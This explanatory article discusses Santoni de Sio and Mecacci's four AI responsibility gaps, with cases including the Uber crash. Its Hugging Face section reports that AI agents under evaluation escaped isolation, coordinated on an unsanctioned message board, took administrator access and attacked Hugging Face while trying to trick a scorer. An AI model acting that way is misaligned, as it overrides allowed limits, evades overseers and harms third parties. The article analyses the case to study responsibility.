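# Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's four responsibility gaps with artificial intelligence

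## What is the responsibility gap, and what was in dispute before 2021?

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* is a 2021 paper by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio, of Delft University of Technology, and Giulio Mecacci, of Radboud University. It is about the "responsibility gap", a situation in which harm involving a machine seems to call for a responsible person, but no one can fairly be held responsible. Suppose a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, although its makers tested it carefully and its passenger broke no rule. The pedestrian's family wants to know who is to blame, but there may be no one to blame.

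Earlier writers mostly treated the responsibility gap as one problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that it is at least four connected gaps: in culpability (blame for wrongdoing), moral accountability (people's duty to explain themselves to one another), public accountability (public agents' duty to justify their conduct to a public forum), and active responsibility (the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals). Their remedy is "meaningful human control", which means designing a technology, together with the people, organisations and rules around it, to fit the reasons and capacities of the relevant people.

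Two complaints about the existing debate prompted the paper. Lawyers and moral philosophers have long known that "responsibility" has several meanings, yet writers on AI rarely specified which one they thought was missing. They also concentrated on machines that learn, although a large bureaucracy with simple software can produce a harm that no individual in it could have prevented. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) describes such gaps as arising for governments and corporations too, wherever leading theories assign people less responsibility than strong intuitions suggest somebody should bear.

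### Matthias's dilemma

The AI debate goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator of a machine answers for what it does. Matthias thinks this fair as long as the machine behaves as its operating manual describes. If it explodes, or fails to stop when the operator brakes, people excuse the operator, because the operator no longer had control over it. But machines that learn, through neural networks and similar methods, go on changing in use, and no manual can list in advance everything they will do. The argument, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci restate it, goes roughly like this:

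1. A person is culpable for a harm only if that person had knowledge of what would happen and control over it.
2. A learning machine changes its behaviour through contact with its surroundings, so nobody can predict or control what it will do.
3. So no person is culpable for what the machine does.
4. Society must therefore either give up learning machines or give up holding people responsible for what those machines do.

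Matthias adds that doing without the machines is "not a realistic option", which leaves the gap as the outcome to expect.

The second step is a strong claim, since Matthias holds that prediction is impossible in principle and not just hard. Even if he is right, the third step does not immediately follow, because a person who cannot predict a machine's behaviour can still know that it is unpredictable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a military commander who knowingly sends such a system on a mission that ends in the unlawful killing of civilians. They argue that, with enough knowledge and training, the commander can be culpable for the decision to deploy it. Matthias's argument therefore works best for harms that nobody had any particular reason to expect.

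Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that neither the programmers, the commanders, nor the machine would be morally responsible for a wrongful killing, as The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* recounts. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths of non-combatants, so an army that uses such weapons risks fighting unjustly.

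### Control and luck

Matthias's first step rests on an older idea, the control principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) formulates it as the claim that people are morally assessable only to the extent that what they are assessed for depends on factors under their control. It follows that if two people differ only in ways neither controlled, nobody should judge one more harshly than the other. Everyday reactions often fit this principle. If a woman steps on your toes and you learn that somebody pushed her, you will probably stop wanting to blame her.

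In other cases people ignore the principle when they judge. Bernard Williams, who introduced the phrase "moral luck" in the 1970s, described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Bystanders will rightly try to console him, but they would think it odd if he shrugged off the death. He will feel something about it that none of them feels, which Williams named agent-regret. Thomas Nagel, in a reply to Williams, emphasized judgment. He held that moral luck occurs wherever people still judge someone for something that depends in significant part on factors beyond that person's control, and he distinguished four kinds of moral luck.

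- Resultant luck is luck in how things turn out: two drivers forget to have their brakes checked, the brakes fail on both cars, and only one driver finds a child in the road.
- Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations a person meets: some Nazi collaborators might have led exemplary lives if their employers had transferred them to Argentina in 1929.
- Constitutive luck is luck in one's character and dispositions, cowardice for instance.
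- Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what one does, which is more or less the classic problem of free will.

Matthias's argument needs the control principle, though Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do not frame their paper in these terms. Without that principle, the fact that nobody controlled the machine does not imply that nobody is culpable. If outcomes beyond a person's control can properly add to that person's blame, then a manufacturer whose machine kills someone may be to blame for the death, and there is no gap. Demirtas (2023), in *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, reports that Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer reject one argument for the gap because they hold that resultant moral luck exists, though they do not defend this claim.

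The principle may also prove more than Matthias wants. Nagel observed that if we apply it consistently, to circumstances and character as well as results, the area of legitimate moral judgment shrinks "to an extensionless point", and nobody is culpable for anything, with or without machines. Matthias's own wording is more modest. In the definition quoted in *The Start Button Problem* (2025), the gap arises because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions", and "enough" implies a threshold. A driver with a well-kept lorry presumably has enough control to be responsible for how he drives, even though he does not control whether a child runs into the road. So Matthias has to show that learning machines push people below the threshold, although lorries, bridges and rifles do not, and his critics doubt that he can.

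### Fatalists and deflationists

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" for presenting the gap as new and intractable, and they dispute both claims. Companies and bureaucracies produced harms without culprits long before learning software existed. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding a responsible individual when many people each contributed a little. AI adds technical opacity to this older problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think better design of the whole arrangement of people and machines could reduce the gap. They also criticize fatalists for considering only culpability.

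"Deflationists" hold that the responsibility gap is neither new nor a problem. In the simplest version of this view, if AI in medicine, transport or war reduces total deaths, society should not worry much that no one is to blame for some of the remaining ones. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci find this too crude because it obscures individuals' rights and duties and ignores how fairly the risks are distributed.

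Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller's *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) offers a version that avoids this objection. It defends the use of lethal autonomous weapons on the assumptions of just war theory, which Sparrow also relied on, whereas earlier defenders had mostly appealed to good consequences. Simpson and Müller grant that some killings by such weapons may have no culprit. They reply that society already accepts having no one to blame when a bridge or building collapses, provided the builders took all reasonable precautions and nobody could reasonably have prevented the collapse.

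For Simpson and Müller, it is acceptable because society has met two obligations, which are to reduce the total risk that a technology brings and to minimise the risk to each person it affects. The second means that a gain for the majority does not excuse a loss imposed on someone else. A driving system that cut road deaths overall but made cycling more dangerous would therefore meet the first obligation but not the second. Engineers must also keep the rate of failure as low as is technologically feasible; if a strict tolerance level is out of reach, then "the best we can do is good enough". Once these conditions are met, nobody is to blame for the accidents that remain, and nobody has a moral complaint about that. What matters is therefore whether the technology redistributes risk fairly, and Simpson and Müller argue that some killer robots will.

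Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that society should not pursue culpability at all costs, and that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable. But they doubt that Simpson and Müller have given a fair way of telling which gaps those are.

Their first objection concerns reasonable care. There is broad agreement on what a careful bridge builder does. But lawyers, they say, are now arguing about whether anyone can set such standards for AI, so assuming them comes close to begging the question. They cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who argued that the usual assumptions in US law about what a defendant intended, knew or could foresee may not hold when a system's behaviour is emergent. The idea that a designer or manager has exclusive control of a product also fits badly when manufacturers, programmers and users all shape what it does. The fairness test may be hard to apply in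 advance, because the people who design an opaque system may be unable to know that it discriminates.

This seems right, but it doesn't refute Simpson and Müller's central claim that if risks are low and fairly spread, an accident for which no one is to blame is not morally outrageous. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci more or less accept this claim, but they question whether anyone can tell that a given AI system's risks are low and fairly spread.

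The second objection is that a standard of "as low as technologically feasible" sounds like a technical matter, which invites society to leave the decision to engineers. Engineers may then sincerely conclude that nobody is to blame because they did all that anyone could expect, when well-informed outsiders would have expected more. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw a comparison with medical negligence. Courts used to rely exclusively on professional opinion to decide whether a doctor had fallen short, but they have tended to move away from this after recognising that the profession's view can be biased, too conservative or protective of its own members. The standard also does little to encourage invention, because engineers can meet it by doing the best that current technology allows.

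The charge of technocracy is the weaker of the two. Simpson and Müller infer a public responsibility to regulate how companies design and manufacture killer robots, so they hardly leave engineers to judge their own work. But part of the worry remains, because a regulator would still depend on engineers to learn what is feasible.

### A later deflationist

Huzeyfe Demirtas defended deflationism in a 2025 article, "AI responsibility gap: not new, inevitable, unproblematic", which grew out of the last chapter of Demirtas's 2023 dissertation. Demirtas uses "responsibility" to mean deserving blame or praise, so the article addresses only one of the 2021 paper's four forms, culpability.

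On this view, the gap is not new, because older tools also behave in ways nobody foresaw, as when a car malfunctions or an arrow hits a non-combatant. One could object that a learning machine is unpredictable by design, while a car is unpredictable because of a fault. Demirtas replies that it is unclear why this should affect whether anyone is to blame. If AI is harder to predict, the difference is one of degree, and older tools also vary in how predictable they are.

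Demirtas's argument that the gap is inevitable goes much further than anything in Matthias, because it depends on rejecting resultant moral luck altogether. If you turn on a light and the switch, unknown to you, also starts a torture machine in the next room, you are not to blame for the torture, so not all the actual results of an action can count towards blame. If only the results that you expected, or should have expected, count, then blame depends on the expectation and not on whether the result came about. Demirtas concludes that outcomes never affect how blameworthy anyone is, or what they are blameworthy for. It follows that every harm AI causes falls into a responsibility gap.

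To show that this is harmless, Demirtas imagines a soldier who deploys a drone that mistakes a non-combatant for a threat and kills him. If the soldier did everything she should have, the death is a terrible accident. If she skipped the inspections, she is blameworthy for deploying the drone. How blameworthy she is depends only on what she had done by then, so a court may punish her whether or not anyone dies. She may also owe the family amends, since duties to repair do not require blame. A farmer, for example, owes compensation for damage his animal does even when he is not at fault. Demirtas also argues that if gaps of this kind made a war unjust, wars fought with arrows would be unjust too.

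Much of the disagreement with the fatalists is over what counts as a responsibility gap. In the case of the skipped inspections, someone is culpable, so few of those who worry about responsibility gaps would say there is one. Demirtas counts it as a gap only because the soldier is to blame for the deployment but not for the death. In the case without fault, the verdict depends on the soldier having made sure that the drone passed every inspection and on it being unreasonable to expect her to foresee the death. Somebody has to decide what those inspections should cover and how much foresight to demand of her, and the dissertation offers no more guidance on this than Simpson and Müller did.

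## What are the four gaps, and what causes each?

In 1968 the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished four senses of responsibility, which he called role-, causal, capacity- and liability-responsibility. A captain has role-responsibility for a ship, a storm may be causally responsible for its sinking, and a court may hold the owner liable for the lost cargo. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci revise Hart's list, drawing on later writers, chiefly the legal philosopher John Gardner, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens and the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel. Their own four forms all concern what people owe or deserve, so the list no longer includes causal responsibility.

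### Culpability

Culpability is blameworthiness for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control. After a serious harm, victims and society want to know whether someone's wrongdoing caused it and, if that person had no justification or excuse, to condemn and perhaps punish them. A culpability gap arises when people acted wrongly but all have a good excuse.

Many acts are wrong but excused. A traveller who takes a stranger's suitcase from the carousel has no right to do so, but he is probably not to blame if it looked exactly like his own.

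Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example is a crash involving a car with an automated driving system. One firm makes the car, another supplies its digital systems, and a third provides the machine learning, which draws on data from many other drivers. One public agency sets standards for the vehicles, another regulates traffic, and a third trains and licenses drivers. Different choices along this chain would have prevented the crash, but nobody in the chain could reasonably have predicted it or prevented it alone.

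Part of the cause is the long chain of people involved, which is the old problem of many hands. Machine learning makes this problem worse because it makes the car's behaviour hard to predict and opaque. The behaviour may change from one second to the next as new data arrive, and the people who control, regulate or even design the system may have no easy access to the reasoning behind it. Both make it harder for any individual to meet the usual conditions for blame.

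Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry about cases where nobody is culpable mainly because people who can legitimately avoid blame for wrong behaviour have less reason to prevent it. Victims are also less likely to receive compensation. People who are angry about an accident may find no proper target for their anger, which can leave them feeling helpless, or sceptical that anyone can put wrongs right. John Danaher, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite, warned that people in this position may look for a scapegoat.

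### Do culpability gaps make people careless?

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, quotes the worry about incentives and rejects it. He imagines an engineer who builds, programs and operates an autonomous vehicle by herself. She cannot predict what it will do, and she makes no effort to anticipate or reduce the risks. The vehicle injures some bystanders. Königs thinks she is plainly to blame, and would be even more so if she had known the risk was high or had wanted the harm. His argument then goes like this:

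1. A responsibility gap would remove an incentive to take care only if it excused people who were careless or malicious.
2. A machine's autonomy does not excuse carelessness or malice.
3. So responsibility gaps, if there are any, do not remove the incentive to take care.

He runs the argument separately for blame, for the duty to pay damages and for punishment. He adds that it might be fair to impose damages or punishment even on people who are not blameworthy. He also challenges anyone who believes in such gaps to say what behaviour a machine's autonomy excuses that would have been blameworthy with an ordinary machine, if it doesn't excuse negligence, recklessness or malice.

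This argument is persuasive against Matthias, who thought the machine's unpredictability was enough to remove blame. It is less persuasive against Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, because Königs's engineer works alone. Königs set the case up that way to avoid the problem of many hands, which he sets aside at the start of his article, although he expects some of his findings to apply to it.

If the firm that supplied the car's digital systems skipped its tests, it is culpable, however many other firms were involved. But if each firm tested its own part properly and the crash came from the way the parts interacted, it may be unclear whose job it was to test the combination. Then no firm was clearly careless, and none has much reason to fear blame for leaving the combination untested next time. Königs's second premise is still true in this case, but it doesn't help, because what counts as careless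 isn't settled until somebody has decided who should check what.

Königs also says he is discussing the penalties people could justly face, not the ones they actually face. This is a fair way to read the 2021 paper, which speaks of people who avoid blame "legitimately", but it leaves out a more practical problem. A firm that was careless with an opaque system is blameworthy on Königs's account, yet it is unlikely to be penalised if nobody can prove the carelessness.

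Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that Königs cannot accept that responsibility gaps exist and remain indifferent to them, just as there cannot be calamities that bother nobody. But Königs had already written in a footnote that if a gap is by definition a problematic absence of responsibility, then his claim is just that there are no gaps. Champagne's objection is therefore mostly about the word "gap", and it does not settle whether anyone will take less care.

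### Moral accountability

Moral accountability is a person's duty, in some circumstances, to explain their reasons and actions to others. People often ask for such explanations with no thought of blame, as when they ask someone why they turned down a job. Gardner called this duty "basic responsibility" because he saw it as the core of being a reflective person in society. People would usually rather avoid culpability, but they have good reason to want to be accountable in this sense. Exchanging reasons also builds trust and helps people find out why something happened, and those who expect questions tend to think harder about how their actions affect others.

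Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who uses an AI system for diagnosis. The developers train it on well-established cases, and the doctor then applies it to a new patient. She cannot see how it tells positive cases from negative ones, and to a large extent neither can the developers. If the patient asks why she thinks he is ill, she may have little to tell him. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that doctors in this position will gradually lose the ability, and perhaps the willingness, to discuss their own part in the decision.

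Besides opacity, another cause is long chains of decisions, which make it hard for people to see whose reasoning governed the outcome. Companies also keep secret the workings of systems they understand, partly to prevent industrial espionage and partly to tie customers to their support services. And people may lack the incentive or the occasion to explain themselves. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are particularly concerned about engineers, who find it difficult to discuss a technology's purpose with one another.

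The doctor's duty is to explain her own reasons, and she may still have a good one, which is that the system has been right about most patients like this one. Doctors trust laboratory tests on similar grounds. But she can't say which facts about the patient led to the system's diagnosis, so the patient can't point out that one of them is wrong. That matters a great deal if he has grounds to dispute the diagnosis, but much less if he only wants to know whether to rely on it.

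### Public accountability

Public accountability is a special, more demanding form of accountability that applies to politicians, civil servants and others with a public function. Bovens defines it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, so the forum has powers that a friend asking for an explanation does not. Bovens values public accountability because it supports democratic control, limits corruption and forces agencies to study their own failures.

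The 2021 paper draws here on research by Stavros Zouridis and colleagues into how software changed public administration. In older agencies, case workers dealt with citizens directly and had considerable discretion. Someone who was refused a benefit could question the person who refused it. Software has since restricted what case workers can decide. Their discretion passed to the programmers who translate legislation into code and the analysts who acquire and process the data.

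Citizens cannot easily question these people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, following Guido Noto La Diega, describe the obstacles as technical, organisational and legal "black boxes". The technical black box is an algorithm that nobody can follow. The others come from how governments arrange the work. Agencies often hire private companies, which are not politically accountable and may refuse to disclose how their systems function. Even when an agency employs its own programmers, the public and the courts rarely see what they do. Agencies also pass data to one another, so several small errors can add up to a wrong decision that no official made, and the citizen may not know where to complain. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018) describes contractors who could not or would not explain mistakes in the systems some US states used to allocate welfare benefits.

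An agency that outsources work to a secretive contractor's program has a public accountability gap, even if the program only follows fixed rules and doesn't learn from data.

### Active responsibility

Culpability, moral accountability and public accountability are forms of passive responsibility, which concerns what has already happened. Active responsibility covers the goals and values people should promote and the harm they should prevent in the future. As far as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci know, nobody had described a gap in active responsibility before. They divide it in two, using terms from van de Poel and Martin Sand.

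A gap in "obligation" exists when people do not realise what their duty is. The example is a manager at an IT company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public by making life more comfortable. She also believes it is not her job to limit the damage they may do to people's well-being, privacy or political freedom. She learned to think this way from her education or the business culture she grew up in.

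A gap in "virtue" exists when people know their duty but lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. Soldiers with a new AI weapon may know that they must obey international law but still use the weapon illegally, because they had too little technical training or had not learned to resist pressure from their superiors.

Udo Pesch, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite, offers an explanation specific to engineers. They work in networks that include universities, companies and public bodies, and it is often unclear whether they should act as scientists, technicians or businesspeople, or aim for truth, innovation or market share. Pesch traces this confusion to the period when the state, the market and science were taking shape as institutions. Philosophers and statesmen thought systematically about the purpose of each, but technology never received the same attention.

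Calling this a responsibility gap strains the usual sense a little, because someone responsible is easy to find. The manager has a duty and fails to see it. If she ought to have seen it, she may be culpable for the harm that follows, and then there is an active responsibility gap without a culpability gap. If her upbringing excuses her, the active responsibility gap has produced a culpability gap. The influence can also run the other way, since people who expect neither blame nor questions have less reason to find out what their duties are. This is why Santoni de Sio and Mecacci insist that the gaps are connected, and why closing one may not be enough.

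Two causes of the four gaps, the opacity of machine learning and its dependence on new data, are fairly recent. Banning machine learning would remove these but not the older causes, which are the involvement of many people, trade secrets, outsourcing and unclear professional roles.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by using software tools. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci published their four categories in 2021, before this case, and the investigators did not apply them, so the analysis here is this report's own.

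OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some safeguards to see their full abilities, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and reasoning for the evaluation group METR. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly received impossible tasks and were trying to trick the automated scorer. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

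California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

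**Is anyone culpable?** That depends largely on who knew what. In its own technical report, OpenAI gives roughly this sequence:

- In late May agents got onto the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this activity.
- On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. The on-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that the run did not have to stop.
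- On July 5 staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. They took it offline and added restrictions.
- On July 7 the evaluations resumed. Agents reached the internet again the next day, through a different and previously unknown flaw.

OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognize the significance of the agents' messages at the time. So the problem of many hands can arise inside one company. The team that noticed something in May, the on-call staff in June and the leaders in July could each claim that they knew only part of what was happening.

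Nobody could have foreseen the particular flaw, but that is a weak excuse if somebody should have foreseen that agents that had escaped once would escape again. If the state can prove this, the company did not take due care, so by Königs's test there is no culpability gap for it. There might still be one for individuals. The state is suing two OpenAI organisations, with placeholders for defendants it has not identified, and a ruling on public nuisance or unfair competition would not settle which person deserves moral blame. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but not that they should have.

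**Can the people involved explain themselves?** The agents were in one respect less opaque than the doctor's diagnostic system, because they wrote out much of their reasoning and the investigators could read it. But there were more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

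But moral accountability is about people's reasons. Hugging Face might reasonably ask why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. OpenAI says its report focuses on technical lessons and that it is reviewing its handling of such incidents separately, which leaves much of the human side to that second review. Even how OpenAI found out is disputed. OpenAI writes that it detected suspicious activity on July 19 and informed Hugging Face the next day. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack.

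**Is there a forum that can judge the company?** Strictly, public accountability applies only to public agents, and OpenAI is a private company. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci seem to want to apply it more widely, since they call for better public accountability for those who design AI systems "operating in the public space".

The METR investigation meets part of Bovens's definition. Wijk and colleagues could ask questions and publish a judgement, but they could not impose consequences. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, and its own response to the incident was out of scope. The investigators disclose these limits and state that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those they mention. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting decisions.

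A court has more of the powers that Bovens had in mind. Fifteen states have also jointly demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California alleges that the extent of the violations is still unknown because of OpenAI's lack of transparency. OpenAI calls its effort since the incident "extensive and transparent".

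**Did people neglect a duty to prevent harm?** A gap in obligation looks unlikely, at least for the company as a whole. The state alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, so the company apparently knew what it was supposed to do. The state's account is closer to a gap in virtue. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety" (quoted from the Guardian in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*, 2026). On this view, OpenAI's staff were a bit like the soldiers under pressure from their superiors. OpenAI's own timeline fits a different failure of virtue, a lack of capacity, in which staff saw warnings but the people who needed to understand them did not. Both accounts may be true. The reply that every major lab faces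 the same challenge may be a fair complaint about being singled out, but it is a weak defence here, because if the labs had identified the challenge before July, OpenAI had all the more reason to guard against it.

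## How do the authors propose to close the gaps, and would it work?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think explainable AI, which is research into systems whose workings people can study and understand, is useful but neither sufficient nor necessary for closing the gaps. Similarly, the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote out much of their reasoning, and investigators could read it afterwards, but that did not stop the attack.

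Explainable AI isn't sufficient because an explanation may come late and make sense only to a few specialists, in which case nobody foresees the harm in time to prevent it. Explainable AI also doesn't address organisational causes, such as a contractor's secrecy.

Explainability isn't necessary for responsibility because people can be responsible for choosing to use a system that they cannot explain. Besides the military commander, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the examples of a car company's manager and the chair of a road safety agency. If they let a vehicle onto public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour, they are culpable for that decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are less sure about the developers, who have less say in such decisions.

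They call the belief that better technology is enough "technical solutionism". "Legal solutionism" is the same belief about new laws.

### Who pays and who is responsible

Some legal scholars have discussed schemes that would compensate the victims of AI accidents without proof of fault. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested "electronic personhood", a legal status under which a machine could owe damages. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do not object to compensation, but they complain that these schemes settle who pays, not who is responsible or how to prevent the next accident. Courts need proof of causation and of serious harm, so they cannot punish a firm whose recklessness happens to hurt nobody. A rich company may also find it easier to pay damages than to change what it does.

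The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but formally withdrew it in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. A revised Product Liability Directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 8 December 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want a new AI liability law, while the centre-right thinks the AI Act is enough.

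Besides deciding who pays, the revised directive may help victims find out what happened. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to do so. But the evidence will mostly concern the product, not anyone's reasons for releasing it. A manufacturer can also generally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so the victim of an unforeseeable failure, the case that worried Matthias, may get no compensation.

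### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's own remedy, "meaningful human control", comes from a 2018 paper by Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The phrase was already common in debates about autonomous weapons, where it usually meant that a designated operator could intervene. But an operator with a stop button may still have little idea when to press it.

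Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted an account of control that would explain why control matters for responsibility. They took it from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from their own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons. A driver who would have braked for a child has this kind of control over her driving, but a driver having a seizure does not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea from one person's mind to a whole socio-technical system, which is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions:

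- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design, development or use knows what it can and cannot do. That person also understands that others may legitimately hold them responsible for it, and is able to live up to this role.

To check tracking, designers first list everyone who shapes what the system does, along with their reasons. In a 2020 paper on cars that people can drive either manually or automatically, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio ordered such reasons by how close they are to the car's behaviour. A driver's intention to brake now is very close, her plan to get home is further away, and a regulator's aim of reducing road deaths is further still. On this account the regulator may also have some control, though an engineer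 might look only for the person who can work the brakes. To check tracing, designers ask whether the people on the list have the knowledge, skill and motivation that their roles require.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci connect the two conditions to the four gaps roughly as follows.

| Gap | What tracking adds | What tracing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Companies and regulators become candidates for blame, as well as operators | Somebody had a fair chance to prevent the harm, and nobody takes the blame without such a chance |
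| Moral accountability | More people owe an explanation | Users such as the doctor understand the system and their own part in the decision |
| Public accountability | More public bodies owe an explanation | Officials, and not only contractors and IT experts, can answer the public's questions |
| Active responsibility | Managers, designers and policymakers notice conflicts between values and see what they have a duty to design for | People gain the knowledge, ability, opportunity and motivation to do their duty |

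Tracking does not require anyone to program moral values into the software, because the people in the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons. Even a self-driving car with no supervisor might meet the condition in a dedicated lane with readable signs. A fully autonomous weapon on a present-day battlefield probably would not, and neither would some learning systems that can reprogram themselves. The remedy is presumably not to use these systems, which is one of the two options in Matthias's dilemma. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think society faces this dilemma for some systems, whereas Matthias thought it did for learning machines in general.

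The doctor is a harder case for tracing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci write that she should keep the capacity to understand how the diagnostic system functions, but in their own example even its developers largely cannot. She can meet this requirement if "understand" means knowing how often the system is wrong, and for which kinds of patient. But if she must know why it reached this diagnosis, she needs explainable AI, and explainability is necessary after all, at least for some gaps in moral accountability.

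### The Uber crash

In March 2018 a car that Uber was testing in automated mode killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensing system had failed, but a human operator was on board and could have intervened. In 2020 prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the charge was too simplistic because it was based on the assumption that whoever can stop the car is in control of it.

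Applying tracking brings in two more parties, Uber and Arizona's authorities. Uber chose to test features on public roads before they were safe, to develop them faster. Arizona's authorities allowed this because they wanted to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think it fair, at least at first sight, to attribute some culpability to both, and they infer that both owed Herzberg's relatives and the public an explanation.

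The case against Uber seems much stronger than the case against Arizona. Uber knew that the features were unfinished and put them on the road anyway, as the car company's manager did. Wanting to attract companies isn't wrong, so Arizona's culpability depends on whether its officials took reasonable care to check the tests. Tracking shows whose reasons led to the crash, but we still need a standard of care to tell which of those people did wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accused Simpson and Müller of assuming this same standard.

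Tracing is more useful for judging the operator. People who supervise a system that is nearly always right tend to become less vigilant and worse at noticing its errors. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, cites research on this "automation complacency". If Uber had not studied whether people could stay attentive for a whole shift, or trained its operators to do so, it gave the operator a role she was likely to fail in. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people may then scapegoat the driver. They cite Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because she absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

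The prosecution ended in July 2023, two years after the 2021 paper appeared, when the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber, so only Vasquez was prosecuted. She may have been culpable for her inattention and Uber for relying on her to stay attentive, so blaming Uber more need not reduce her share of the blame.

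### Is there a culpability gap to close?

Khomkhunsorn accepts meaningful human control but denies that AI creates a culpability gap. Khomkhunsorn argues that a case is one of "blameless harm" if nobody intended the harm, nobody was negligent or reckless, and the accident was entirely beyond anyone's control, as when a careful driver hits a pedestrian who suddenly runs into the road. It would be a mistake to insist that somebody is to blame in such cases. In all other cases somebody is to blame, because culpability requires only weak, indirect control. People have this control if they design the whole system to track moral reasons, even when they leave particular decisions to the machine.

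The second half of this argument assumes that the system tracks the relevant reasons. Weak control exists only if it does, and plenty of systems may not. So at most the argument shows that a well-designed system would have no culpability gap, which is what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hope. Khomkhunsorn says people can find the culprit "at least theoretically", but leaves open how to tell blameless harm from negligence and how to divide responsibility among many contributors. The chain of car makers, suppliers and agencies was difficult because of these same questions.

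Khomkhunsorn is more worried about moral accountability and active responsibility. People who rely on a dependable machine may stop regarding its results as their own, and a court that blames them afterwards cannot restore that sense of ownership. Khomkhunsorn uses tracing to address this problem, and proposes to develop the moral side of tracing through education. The evidence for this is thin so far. In one study, five groups of computer science students used a nine-step method for ethical decisions while they designed a product. They paid more attention to transparency and responsibility, but the method may not have given them lasting motivation. It is easier for a designer to give operators better information about a machine than to make them willing to act on it.

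Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, reject the concept of a responsibility gap altogether. They define a gap as a case where an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, yet no human being can be blamed. They argue that this is incoherent:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
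3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.
4. So blame cannot be both fitting and impossible.

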